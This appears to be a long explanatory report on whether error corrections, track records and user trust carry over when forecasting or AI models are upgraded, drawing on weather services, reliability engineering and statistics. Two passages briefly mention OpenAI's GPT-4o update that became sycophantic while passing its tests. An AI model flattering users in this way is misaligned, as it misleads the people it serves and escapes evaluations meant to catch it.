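A weather service can run a new version of its model on many past dates and compare the results with the weather that occurred. These runs, called reforecasts, provide enough data to fit a correction before the new version has issued many real forecasts.

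The main drawback is the amount of computing required. *Changes in the Systematic Errors of Global Reforecasts* (Hamill, 2017) describes a set of reforecasts that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration produced with the 2012 version of its global ensemble model, which runs several slightly different forecasts at once. The set has 11 forecasts for every day since the start of 1985, each 15 days long. That is about 109,000 forecasts for the 27 years before the version came into use, and the next major upgrade can make them obsolete. This version also had a known bug that affected temperatures near the ground, which the team left in so that all the forecasts would have the same errors.

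Antolik and Baker think that two to three years of reforecasts are probably enough for most MOS equations, while Hamill stresses the value of decades of data for heavy rain and for forecasts weeks ahead. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different kinds of forecasts. Three years of data include a temperature for every day, but only about 11 cases of heavy rain if it falls on 1% of days. Thirty years would include about 110.

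Reforecasts can also be inconsistent when the forecast model never changes. Every forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that combines new observations with an earlier short forecast. NOAA's reforecasts started from a uniform set of past analyses until February 2011. After that, they started from the analyses of the day, which came from a system that NOAA changed several times.

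Hamill found a jump in CAPE, a measure of the energy available to thunderstorms, in the April to June analyses for the central United States. The value that only a fifth of cases exceeded rose from 800 joules per kilogram before 2011 to about 2,100 afterwards. The likely cause was moister air near the ground, since the dewpoint in the analyses rose by 1 to 3°C in the warm season relative to a stable reference. A thunderstorm correction fitted to the earlier years would have treated ordinary days after 2011 as exceptional.

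The damage depended on the lead time and the variable. One-day forecasts of CAPE shifted strongly, but by day five the model had drifted toward its own typical values and the two periods looked similar. Rainfall forecasts half a day to a day ahead showed no obvious change, though Hamill judged this mostly by eye.

Also rerunning the analyses with the current system would make the record more consistent, but it takes more resources. Hamill therefore advises services to produce reforecasts after a major upgrade has proved stable, not shortly before one. He also suggests judging a proposed upgrade partly by how much it changes the bias. A slightly less accurate model with a small, steady bias may give better corrected forecasts than a more accurate one whose bias keeps changing.

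### Blending old and new data in Canada

Canada introduced model output statistics (MOS) in 1986 and had abandoned it by 1989. Wilson and Casati (2020) explain in *Statistical Postprocessing of Operational NWP Output* that the models were changing too often and that a second model had doubled the work. The Canadian service returned to an older method called perfect prog, which uses equations relating local weather to analyses of the atmosphere and applies them to the model's forecast as if it were perfect. Those equations can stay in use after an upgrade, but they do not remove the model's own bias. By the mid-1990s the short-range forecasts had become so poor that the service needed a better method.

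Its replacement, updateable MOS (UMOS), went into operation in 2000. It stores running totals and not individual cases. For a regression with one variable, it needs only the number of cases and the sums of x, y, x² and xy, where x is the forecast and y the observation. The slope is then

b = (nΣxy − ΣxΣy) / (nΣx² − (Σx)²).

The system adds each day's results to the totals and refits the equations about once a week. When the model changes, the system starts a new set of totals. It blends the versions by taking a weighted sum of the sets.

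For temperature, the weights follow these rules:

- With fewer than 30 cases from the new version, the equations use only old data.
- From 30 to 300 new cases, they use both. A new case counts up to 1.6 times, and the old cases share whatever weight is needed to bring the total to the equivalent of 300 cases.
- From 300 new cases onward, they use only new data.

For wind, the limits are 30 and 325 cases. For the probability of rain, they are 35 and 350, because those equations took longer to settle.

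Suppose there are 50 new cases and 600 old ones. At full weight, the new cases count as 80 and the old ones as 220, or about 0.37 each. The new version therefore supplies 8% of the cases but 27% of the weight. If the upgrade removed a 2-degree bias, as in the earlier example, the blended formula would still add about 1.5 degrees of the old correction, and the forecasts would improve only gradually.

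The transition can take more than a year. UMOS keeps separate equations for the warm season (23 April to 6 November) and the cold season, and each daily run adds one case per station and lead time. The warm season lasts 198 days, so a model version installed in April would not reach 300 warm-season cases until the following summer.

#### Results after two model changes

After a major model change in 1998, the Canadian team's equations often switched to different predictors after relatively little new data. From then on, the coefficients shifted a little each week, but the equations' structure rarely changed much. The share of variation they explained stayed almost the same throughout. According to the Canadian Meteorological Centre's *CMC forecast system*, trial forecasts of temperature, wind and rain probability were better than perfect prog forecasts at all lead times up to 48 hours. Wind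 suffered most from the blending, perhaps because the upgrade had changed the model's resolution.

In September 2001 the service changed its regional model and, for the first time, had blended equations ready on the day of the change. A six-week parallel run had supplied about 35 cases from the new version. In the first three weeks of results, from about 220 stations, the raw temperature forecasts were too cold and the corrected ones slightly too warm. The team attributed the warm bias to the old data, in which the model's daily temperature errors had been larger. Under the weighting rule, 35 new cases receive less than a fifth of the total weight, so some overcorrection was to be expected. Even so, the corrected forecasts explained 2 to 3% more of the variation in temperature than perfect prog did. For rain, they did better only over the first 18 hours.

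Mixed data also did better in American tests. Antolik and Baker compared equations based on one cold season of the new model with equations that also used the previous season of the old one. The mixed equations were slightly more accurate over the next cold season as a whole, with temperature errors differing by at most 0.2°F. The old data bring in the old model's bias but also cover a wider range of weather. Antolik and Baker expect mixing to work only when the versions are "substantively similar", and not when the two models differ greatly in design.

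UMOS also takes a lot of work to maintain. The service has to keep separate totals for each of more than 700 locations, and for each lead time, season, daily run, model and type of forecast. In 2018 it replaced the UMOS forecasts of rain probability and cloud with smoothed model output. Wilson and Casati note that the smoothed output was easier to manage but was not corrected for model bias. The UMOS forecasts of temperature, dewpoint and wind were still running in 2020.

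### Using only the most recent forecasts

A service can also discard the long record and correct each forecast using the errors from the past few weeks. Erickson and colleagues describe a test of a correction that used 30 days of MOS forecasts and observations for each station. Thirty days after an upgrade, that window contains no forecasts from the old version.

Until the averaging window contains only forecasts from the new version, it mixes errors from both versions. If the upgrade removed a 2-degree bias, a correction based on a 30-day average would still add 1 degree on day 15. The team can restart the window at the switch, but the estimate is noisy while it rests on only a few days of data. If random errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees, a 10-day average has a standard error of about 0.6 degrees (2/√10), and more if errors on neighbouring days are alike.

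A short window of data is enough to estimate an average error, but not a formula with many coefficients. Erickson and colleagues doubted that a short window would work for rain, low cloud or precipitation type, because it contains few rare events. Antolik and Baker add that 30 to 60 days may not represent the weather to come. A correction learned in a calm, dry month may fail when storms arrive.

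Erickson and colleagues also tried a window of one day. Their formula is

corrected forecast = forecast − (yesterday's forecast for today − today's analysis).

If yesterday's run forecast 14°C for today and the analysis shows 15.5°C, the model was 1.5 degrees too cold. Adding 1.5 degrees to a three-day forecast of 12°C corrects it to 13.5°C. This works only if the bias appears quickly, stays about the same at longer lead times and is larger than the random error in a single day's forecast.

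The team applied the formula to temperatures at several heights in the old archive, fitted new MOS equations to the results and used those equations with the new model, rather than publishing the formula's output directly. This made the old record useful again because the equations depended less on the bias of one version. In the test from mid-April to mid-May 2001, the method reduced the cold bias by about 1.5°F at all but the shortest lead time. It also worked from May to August, though in the spring test it helped less at long lead times.

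### A machine-learned model with new inputs

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), and a machine-learned one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). AIFS predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses its predictions as input to forecast further ahead. It learned from decades of past analyses, and each of its forecasts starts from an IFS analysis. An upgrade of the IFS therefore changes the inputs of AIFS even if its weights stay the same.

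On 12 May 2026, ECMWF upgraded the IFS from cycle 49r1 to cycle 50r1. The new cycle links the ocean and atmosphere more closely, has a new sea-ice model and represents snow on sea ice better. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the existing AIFS did noticeably worse when it started from the new analyses. Its errors in temperature two metres above the ground grew by up to 20%. Although the new analyses describe the atmosphere better, the forecasts got worse because AIFS had been trained on the old ones.

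ECMWF retrained AIFS before the switch, using five months of prototype data from the new cycle. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. The team first added a final stage of training on the prototype data alone, but the model either overfitted or failed to learn the new conditions properly, depending on the size of the training steps. Mixing the prototype data with older operational data in the last part of training worked better. Similarly, with MOS, a short record of the new version was more useful together with the old record than alone.

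The retrained version, AIFS v2, was clearly better than its predecessor when both started from the new analyses. When each version started from the analyses it was built for, AIFS v2 was still better in most respects over the first five days, but its errors in Arctic temperature near the ground were up to 30% larger. Its forecasts of temperature near the ground were also less accurate in the tropics, where the new links between ocean and atmosphere had changed the analyses.

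The training data probably explain much of the Arctic result. They covered mid-May to September 2024 and December 2024, so December was the only winter month. The published comparison covers January to March 2026, when sea ice is extensive, and the training set had no prototype data from that time of year. Clare and colleagues also point to the shortage of winter data and expect the problem to shrink as more arrive. They call the remaining Arctic effect small, which is hard to reconcile with 30%, even if that figure applies only to the worst areas.

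Part of the difference may come from the data used to judge the forecasts. Chantry and colleagues measured each version's errors against the series of analyses it had started from, so the standard changed along with the forecasts. Wilson and Casati point out that analyses reflect the typical climate of the model used to produce them, especially where observations are sparse. An analysis is therefore not strictly a record of what happened. When the forecasts were compared with actual observations, the losses were less evident, and the ensemble version of AIFS generally still predicted Arctic temperatures better than the upgraded IFS.

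ECMWF accepted the remaining errors because keeping the old AIFS would have been worse. After the IFS changed, the old version would have had to start from analyses that it handled badly, which is why ECMWF's *Implementation of AIFS ENS v2* gives the same date for the IFS and AIFS upgrades. The new version also added forecasts of waves and snow cover and produced more realistic detail. Chantry and colleagues regard it as more useful even where the sharper detail slightly worsened the usual error scores. They plan to use more data from the new IFS cycle in the next AIFS version.

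People who fit their own corrections to AIFS had little time to prepare. ECMWF released test forecasts in advance but advised users to ignore those from before 14 April, which left 28 days of forecasts before the switch. That is just short of the 30 cases Canada's system requires before it uses any new data.

### False rain at fixed points

AIFS Single, which produces one forecast instead of an ensemble, became operational in February 2025 with a fault that average scores could easily miss. It kept predicting rain at certain grid points under clear skies and high pressure. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* mentions one in the Fens, in eastern England, and another in southern Mongolia. The false rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. When real rain fell, the model seemed to add the false rain to it.

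ECMWF traced the fault to how it had weighted errors during training. The model learns by reducing a weighted sum of squared errors in many variables, including temperature, wind and soil moisture. Soil moisture had too much weight, and the model learned a physically impossible link between soil moisture and rain. The balance between training goals had produced errors in one direction, as the balance between reward signals had in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

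ECMWF reduced the weight of soil moisture by a factor of 100, changed as little else as possible and retrained the model. The false rain disappeared. Overall skill and bias remained equivalent, though not identical, so comparing average scores would hardly have distinguished the faulty version from the repaired one. Maps of accumulated rain did show the fault, as isolated spots that recurred in the same places. ECMWF's list dates the repaired version, 1.1, to July 2025, while *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) gives 27 August.

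A local correction would not have solved the problem. The fault appeared in only some forecasts, so subtracting 2 mm a day at the point in the Fens would have removed real rain from the others.

Moldovan and colleagues also describe a rain bias that an earlier upgrade largely removed. The trial version of AIFS predicted light rain too often, and sometimes predicted negative amounts of rain. The next version set all negative values to zero, during training as well as in use. To check that this caused the improvement, the team retrained the new model without the limit, and its rain forecasts were about as poor as the old version's. The new version still predicts heavy rain too rarely. Anyone correcting for excess light rain would have had to refit that correction after the upgrade, while heavy rain forecasts still needed correcting.

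### Lessons for systems with slower outcomes

Hospitals and companies can copy weather services' preparation more easily than their speed. They can run the old and new versions in parallel before the switch to collect the first cases for a new correction, and keep separate totals for each version so they can blend them later. A supplier can release test outputs some weeks ahead, as ECMWF did. Teams can also upgrade systems that depend on each other at the same time, so that a scanner and the software that reads its images, for example, stay compatible.

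Other fields can often run a new version on past cases with far less computing than weather services need, since scoring a stored X-ray takes much less than simulating the atmosphere for 15 days. But their archives, like NOAA's, help only if the archived inputs resemble current ones. In weather forecasting too, a model can look better than it is when tested on outcomes it saw in training. AIFS learned from analyses going back to 1979, so reforecasts for most of the years since then would have this problem.

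Canada's system collects 300 cases in less than two years, but collecting that many can take far longer elsewhere. At the cancer rate in the Norwegian mammography data, finding 300 cancers would require tens of thousands of examinations, and a 30-day window would contain almost no complete outcomes. A team with so few outcomes needs archived cases to fit anything more detailed than a new intercept or threshold.

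Canada's weather service can safely refit its correction equations every week partly because its forecasts don't change the weather. If a hospital or fraud team refit its corrections the same way, they could absorb the effects of treatment or of undetected fraud.

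## How far does the old track record still hold for the new version?

A version's track record is a running comparison of its outputs with actual outcomes. If the old version made 20 errors in its last 1,000 cases, people expect it to make about 20 in the next 1,000. They assume that the next cases will resemble the past ones, and that the system will keep making the same errors on the same kinds of cases. While the system stays unchanged, the second assumption is fairly safe and only the first needs watching, but after an upgrade the second no longer holds.

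After any upgrade, the old record still shows which kinds of cases arrive, how common the condition is and how each case turned out. Only the old outputs go out of date, so a team that stored the inputs can run the paired test described earlier on the old cases. Sometimes this won't work because the team kept only totals, privacy rules forced it to delete patients' images, or the developer trained the new version on the same cases. The team then has to work out what it can infer about the new version from the old error rate.

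That depends on which claim the record has to support. The upgrades described so far suggest this rough order, from the most durable claim to the least:

| Claim based on the old record | How it tends to fare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system ranks cases well | Usually holds | The AUC of Lunit's TB software was 0.76 before the upgrade and 0.78 after it |
| The average error is about a certain size | Can move a lot in either direction | Exact agreement with human search grades rose 13 points with Llama 3.1 and fell 20 points with GPT-5 mini |
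| The errors lean a known way | Often fails | At the old threshold, Lunit's new version flagged 77% of people without TB, up from 54% |
| A particular group gets good results | Can fail while the average improves | A model became more accurate on positive and negative film reviews but less accurate on comedies |
| Disasters are very rare | Hardly carries over | 1,000 cases without a disaster show only that the old version's rate was probably below 0.3% |

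The order is only a guide, because it rests on a handful of upgrades that people chose to study. The last row, on rare disasters, follows from arithmetic. If a disaster happened in 0.3% of cases, 1,000 cases would pass without one about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). So the record was weak evidence about rare disasters even before the upgrade.

### A limit on the new error rate

For yes/no answers, the old error rate and the disagreement rate together limit how bad the new version can be. Take any case that the new version gets wrong. Either the old version gave the same answer, and so was wrong too, or the two versions disagree. Therefore

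new error rate ≤ old error rate + disagreement rate.

Suppose the old version is wrong in 2% of cases and the versions disagree in 3%. In 10,000 cases, that is 200 old errors and 300 disagreements. The new version can make at most 500 errors, or 5%. This happens if it repeats all 200 old errors and is wrong in all 300 disagreements.

The new version's error rate also has a lower limit. In each of the 300 cases where the versions disagree, one of them is wrong, and the old version accounts for at most 200 of those errors. The new version must therefore make at least 100 errors, or 1%. Before any new outcomes arrive, the team knows that the new version's error rate is between 1% and 5%.

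A team can learn even more about the direction of error. If both versions run on the same cases, the share of actual positives is the same for both, so any change in the share of yes answers changes the excess of predicted over actual positives by the same amount. In the 1,000-case example, yes answers rose from 300 to 360. If the record shows that the old version's errors were balanced, the new version must lean toward yes by 6 percentage points. Without that record, the team couldn't rule out that the upgrade had instead removed an old lean toward no.

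#### Rare failures and small groups

The limit is of little use for rare failures. If the old version made a dangerous error in 1 of every 100,000 cases and the two versions disagree in 3% of cases, the limit on the new version's rate of dangerous errors is 3.001%, about 3,000 times the old rate. The new version could be dangerously wrong in any of the 3,000 cases per 100,000 where the two disagree. The limit becomes useful only when the versions disagree about as rarely as the failure occurs, or when somebody reviews the disagreements.

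Even if the two versions rarely disagree overall, they may disagree often within a small group. Suppose they disagree on 3% of all cases and a group makes up 5% of cases. All the disagreements could fall in that group, and the versions would then disagree on 60% of its cases. The team should measure the disagreement rate within each group that matters, and it also needs the old version's error rate for that group.

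#### The same kind of cases

Adding the old version's error rate to the rate at which the two versions disagree gives an upper limit on the new version's error rate only if both rates come from the same mix of cases. Suppose a tenth of a clinic's scans are difficult, and the versions disagree on 21% of those but on only 1% of routine scans, or 3% overall. If the old version's error rate on all the clinic's scans was 2%, the new version's is at most 5%. A team that measured disagreement on routine scans alone would find 1% and report a limit of 3%.

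Both rates are also estimates. If the old version made 20 errors in 1,000 cases and the two versions disagreed on 30 of another 1,000, the 95% intervals extend up to about 3.1% and 4.3%. Adding these gives a cautious upper limit of a little over 7% for the new version's error rate.

For language models, it can be hard to say what counts as a disagreement between versions. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends that operators measure how often an update changes the type of outcome, for example from answering a request to passing it to a person. This measure misses changes in the content of an answer, as the paper acknowledges. If both versions answer every request, the measure is zero even if the new answers are all wrong, so a team cannot add it to the old rate of wrong answers to get a valid upper limit on the new rate. Counting every difference in wording would make the limit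 valid but far too high. For a useful limit, a person or machine has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

Abbas and colleagues propose estimating their measure on a regression set, a fixed collection of test requests that the operator reuses after every update. They do not test the idea on a real system. The clinic example shows why an operator who tries it should check that the regression set resembles live requests.

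### Counting old cases at a discount

Once outcomes for the new version arrive, the team can combine them with the old record. Suppose the old version made 20 errors in 1,000 cases and the new one makes 10 in its first 100. Using only the new cases would give a noisy estimate, while pooling all 1,100 would assume that both versions have the same error rate.

A power prior is a compromise between these extremes. Ibrahim and Chen proposed it in 2000, and researchers use it in clinical trials to include data from earlier ones. The method starts from the likelihood of the old data, which is the probability of those data under each possible error rate. An analyst raises this likelihood to a power *w* between 0 and 1, as described in *From priors to performance* (2026), an overview of such methods. For yes/no outcomes, this is the same as counting each old case as a fraction *w* of a case.

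The analyst also needs a starting belief. A flat prior treats every error rate as equally plausible at first, and it has the same effect as adding one error and one correct answer to the data. The estimate is then

error rate = (1 + 10 + 20w) / (2 + 100 + 1,000w).

| Weight on the old record | Old record counts as | Estimated error rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 cases, 20 errors | 2.8% | 0.5 points |
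| 0.1 | 100 cases, 2 errors | 6.4% | 1.7 points |
| 0 | nothing | 10.8% | 3.1 points |

The estimate that gives the old track record full weight looks the most precise but fits the new data worst. If the error rate were still 2%, the chance of 10 or more errors in 100 cases would be about 1 in 30,000.

#### Is the weight arbitrary?

If the team chooses how much weight to give the old track record after seeing the results, it can report any error rate from 2.8% to 10.8%. It can avoid this by fixing the weight beforehand, using evidence of how much earlier upgrades changed the error rate.

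Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for this. For a single error rate, the best weight is

w = 1 / (1 + 2ND),

where N is the number of old cases and D measures how far the error rate moved, from p to q:

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

"Best" here means that it gives the lowest expected log-loss, a penalty that grows as a forecast gives less probability to what then happens. If the error rate does not move, D is 0 and the old cases get full weight. For an old error rate of 2%, the formula gives:

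| New error rate | D | Weight for 1,000 old cases | Most that any old record is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.00055 | 0.48 | about 910 new cases |
| 3% | 0.0019 | 0.20 | about 260 new cases |
| 4% | 0.0063 | 0.07 | about 79 new cases |

The last column is 1/(2D), the value that wN approaches as the old record grows. If upgrades tend to move the error rate from 2% to 4%, a record of a million old cases is no more informative about the new version than 79 cases from the new version itself. A longer record gives a more precise estimate of the old error rate, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the upgrade's effect.

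The team does not yet know the new error rate, so it has to estimate D from earlier upgrades. Suppose there were four, each starting from an error rate of 2%, and the rates afterward were 1%, 1.5%, 2.5% and 4%. The average D is 0.0029, which gives each of 1,000 old cases a weight of 0.15. With 10 errors in the first 100 new cases, the estimated error rate is 5.6%.

Four upgrades provide little evidence, but the weight does not have to be exact. According to Reznik, doubling the best weight adds only about 0.15 to the total log-loss, and an estimate of D that is right to within a factor of ten is good enough. Ignoring the difference altogether can add much more. In one of Reznik's calculations, the event rate was 30% in 1,000 old cases and 50% in 4,096 new ones. The expected excess in log-loss was 67.4 when the old cases got full weight and 3.2 when they got the best weight.

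Part of any measured change is also due to chance. If a team measures the error rate before and after an upgrade on separate samples of 1,000 cases, the two rates will typically differ by about 0.6 points even when nothing has changed. The team should allow for this, or it will give old records too little weight.

#### When the upgrade is not typical

Basing the weight on earlier upgrades assumes that the latest one is like them, which is doubtful in this example. None of the four earlier upgrades took the error rate above 4%, but the new version has been wrong in 10% of its first cases. If 10% is its true error rate, the formula makes the old record worth only about 10 cases, and the estimate of 5.6% is far too low.

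Some methods therefore treat the weight as another unknown with its own prior, so that the new data help to set it. Shen (2023) proved in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* that if there is any real difference between the old and new data, such a weight shrinks to zero as the data grow. But the weight does not approach one when the two are fully compatible. Pawel, Aust and Held reached a similar result in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022).

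Reznik argues that only the second property is a fault. The weight on a mismatched old record should fall toward zero as the record grows, because the number of cases it is worth stays at the limit. After an upgrade, a method that always discounts the old record errs in the safer direction, but it wastes some of that record when the upgrade is harmless.

Reznik shows that keeping all 1,000 old cases at a weight of 0.073 works better than the simpler rule of keeping only the last 73 at full weight, because the larger sample gives a less noisy estimate of the old rate. A team also has no reason to lower the weight as new cases arrive, because the new cases gradually outnumber the old ones anyway. Canada's weather service, by contrast, drops its old data completely once it has enough new cases. Reznik's result assumes that the old and new error rates each stay fixed, but weather and patients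 change, so favouring recent cases can still make sense.

When there are records from several past versions, each record can have its own weight. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) reviews methods that estimate these weights together. *ANPP* (2024) mentions a formula by Chen and Ibrahim that links the weight to how much results vary from one dataset to the next. Either approach allows a record from three upgrades ago to count for less than the most recent one.

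Estimating only the total error rate, with a single weight on the old track record, can also hide a new bias. A team that cares about the direction of errors should estimate the false positive and false negative rates separately, each with its own weight on the old record.

### Clean operating records in safety engineering

Engineers who assess railway signals or reactor shutdown systems have long faced this problem when software changes. They often have years of operation without a dangerous failure and want to use that record as evidence that the replacement is safe. They call this a "proven in use" argument.

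According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, the international standard IEC 61508, on safety-related electronic systems, counts past operation as evidence only if it comes from an identical system under identical conditions of use, so the record of even a slightly different version does not qualify. They think this rule may be too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability and the old record is still somewhat relevant. It is difficult, however, to determine how relevant it is.

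The rule suits systems that fail so rarely that testing cannot easily replace a lost record. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act), an engineer needs about 30,000 demands without a failure. For a limit of 1 in 100 million, the engineer needs about 300 million.

#### The worst case that fits the evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference lets engineers use the old record without claiming too much for it. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could justify one. In the conservative method, the engineer states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior that fits them and reports the least favourable result.

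Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, apply this to a new system that takes over the same job in the same environment. In one of their examples, the premises are:

- The engineer is 99% confident that the old system fails in at most 0.1% of demands.
- The engineer has a stated degree of confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one.
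- The new system has passed a number of tests without failure. The tests resemble real demands and are independent of one another.

The worst-case expected failure rates for the new system are then:

| Tests passed | 90% confident it is no worse | 99% confident | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.17% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.101% | 0.100% |

The 11.1% looks absurdly high for a system that was meant to be an improvement. It comes from the engineer not having said how bad the new system might be if it is worse, so the least favourable prior gives an 11% chance that it fails every time. Ten successful tests make this very unlikely, and after 1,000 the result is close to the old system's 0.1%.

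The worst-case figure never drops below 0.1%, however many tests the new system passes, because the premises are always consistent with both systems failing at exactly that rate. It can drop further if the engineer has grounds to believe that the old system may contain no faults. With 50% confidence that the old system is fault-free, 90% confidence that the new system is no worse and 10,000 successful tests, the worst case is 0.0037%. Such a belief may be reasonable for simple shutdown software, but not for a statistical model that makes known mistakes every week.

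#### Why the old record is not a cautious prior

Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old system's probability distribution as the prior for the new system is not cautious, even when the engineer is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one. The choice seems cautious because it gives no credit for any improvement.

In one example, the old system's expected failure rate is about 0.1%, but the distribution gives some probability to much lower and much higher rates. If an engineer uses this distribution for the new system, 100,000 successful tests bring the expected failure rate down to about 0.0009%. The worst case that fits the premises is 0.0026%, nearly three times as high.

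The distribution of possible failure rates for the old system includes some very bad ones. Successful tests soon rule these out, which lowers the average quickly. An improved system might have moderately bad rates in place of the very bad ones. It is then better than the old system, but its failures are harder to expose, so each successful test lowers the average less.

#### When a better old record makes matters worse

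Salako and colleagues calculated how many demands a new version must handle without failure before an engineer can be 95% confident that it fails on at most 1 in 100 million demands. They assumed that the engineer is already 90% confident that each version meets a goal a hundred times stricter. A system with no predecessor must handle 75.5 million demands without failure.

The analysis then included an old version with a clean record and 95% confidence that the new version is no worse. At first, a longer old record increased confidence in the new version, but in one set-up it reduced confidence beyond about 460 million demands. With an old record of more than about 10 billion demands, the new version needed a huge number of demands of its own.

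This happens because the premises include no assumption about when the new version is likely to be worse. In the worst case, it is worse exactly when the old version is extremely good. A longer clean record makes it more likely that the old version is extremely good, and so gives more weight to the possibility that the new version is worse. An engineer can reply that this worst case is far-fetched, but then has to state and defend a stronger premise about how the two versions are related.

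#### Do the premises fit AI systems?

Salako and colleagues discuss several reasons to be confident that a new version is no worse than the old one. One is that the new version is identical except for fixes to known faults. Fixes can introduce new faults, so Salako and colleagues would limit this confidence according to how often similar fixes have made reliability worse. An added safety monitor gives stronger grounds for confidence, because the combined system should fail only in some of the cases where the old one did.

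Retraining can change every weight in a model and, as described earlier, creates new errors even when the data stay the same. This makes it unlike fixing a known fault in a program, where the programmer can repair one function and leave the rest alone. A filter added to an unchanged model is closer to a safety monitor, provided that blocking an output is always safe.

The assumption that tests are independent is also doubtful. Failures of AI systems often cluster, for instance in images from one make of scanner, so 1,000 tests that include few such images are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) extends the method to cases where engineers doubt that their tests are independent. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference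 Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports that, in such work, even small departures from independence can change the results significantly.

Salako and Muhammad also point out that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. The prior that gives the worst average failure rate may not give the worst chance of surviving the next 1,000 demands, so an engineer has to repeat the analysis for each claim. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that a similar analysis applies if the environment changes instead of the system. The old record is even weaker evidence when both change at once.

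### Does a model family have a record?

People often trust a new release because earlier releases in the same family did well. The three Llama releases mentioned earlier provide a small test of whether that trust is justified. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, each model received one real person's answers to a questionnaire and had to fill in a different questionnaire as that person would, for 40 people per pair of questionnaires. The researchers checked whether the simulated answers to the two questionnaires correlated as they did among 2,058 real people.

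| Release | Match with the real correlations (1 is perfect) | Correct direction | Average error in the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.679 | 13 of 14 pairs | 0.383 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.696 | 13 of 14 pairs | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.649 | 10 of 14 pairs | 0.403 |

The apparent improvement from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 did not continue with Llama 3.3. The paper's abstract says Llama 3.3 was the worst of the releases on two of the three measures, but the paper's figures show it was the worst on all three.

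The net loss of three pairs out of 14 has a p-value of at least 0.25 on the exact test, so it could easily be chance. The researchers also ran a Qwen model on the 14 pairs and on a full set of 139, and it got the direction right for 71% of the small set and 83% of the full one. Many of the pairs share a questionnaire, so they are not independent. The researchers treat the ranking of the releases as only indicative.

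The study is therefore weak evidence that Llama 3.3 is worse at this task. It is better evidence against assuming steady improvement, because Yu and colleagues found the same unevenness in four model families when they tested search grading. Both tasks are unusual, and developers probably do not optimise for them. A model family's record may be more reliable on tasks that its developer tests before every release.

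### Good upgrades as evidence about the developer

A run of good upgrades is some evidence that the developer's process for training, testing and withdrawing versions works, and much of that process stays the same when the model changes. But the number of upgrades is usually small. If each upgrade has the same chance of being good, ten good ones in a row are still compatible with a 26% chance of each being bad, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 5%. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of upgrades are good, a developer would need 29 good ones in a row.

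Frequent small updates would reach that number sooner, but they are weak evidence about a major release. Littlewood and colleagues describe a formal two-stage model for using such a record. It assumes that the failure rates of all systems produced by one process come from a common distribution, which engineers learn from the older systems and apply to the new one. The researchers see two drawbacks. Engineers have to state prior beliefs about the distribution itself, which is even harder than doing so for one system, and they have to show that the older systems are similar.

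A good process can also produce a poor version. Salako and colleagues note that the old version may have been an unusually good product of a worse process. This is more likely if a customer chose the old version because it had the best results of several, since part of its lead was probably luck. The replacement may then do worse, even though the developer's methods have improved.

The track record also depends on how people judged whether an upgrade was good. If nobody had complained about OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, it would have counted as a success because its test results were good. Even if every past upgrade raised average accuracy, we can't know whether any introduced a bias unless somebody compared the errors by direction and by group each time. A developer that publishes its failures may look worse than one that never checks for them.

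Details of how a system was developed are no substitute for evidence of how it performs. Some methods predict reliability from facts about development, such as how many defects a team finds. A standard quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives no guidance on these methods because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

A developer's record can still help to set the confidence that a new version is no worse than the old one, and it matters most when the new version has no record of its own. In an example by Littlewood and colleagues, raising that confidence from 90% to 99% lowers the worst-case failure rate from 11.1% to 2.1% before any tests. After 1,000 successful tests, the same increase lowers it only from 0.104% to 0.101%.

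## When do users' trust and official approval carry over?

People who work with an AI system long enough learn when to overrule it. A doctor may notice that a program is reliable for elderly patients and stop checking its advice about them. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) and the full paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues asked what happens to this knowledge after an upgrade.

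In their example, a program predicts which patients will return to hospital soon after discharge, and an update raises its accuracy from 95% to 98%. The doctor still trusts the program, but the new version makes mistakes on elderly patients that the old version didn't make. If a tenth of the patients are elderly and all the remaining errors fall on them, the program is wrong about one elderly patient in five.

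### A better partner and a worse team

To test this, the researchers hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play a game with an AI partner called Marvin. Marvin labelled each of 150 objects as defective or not. The player could accept the label or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a player who accepted every label would break even. To earn money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

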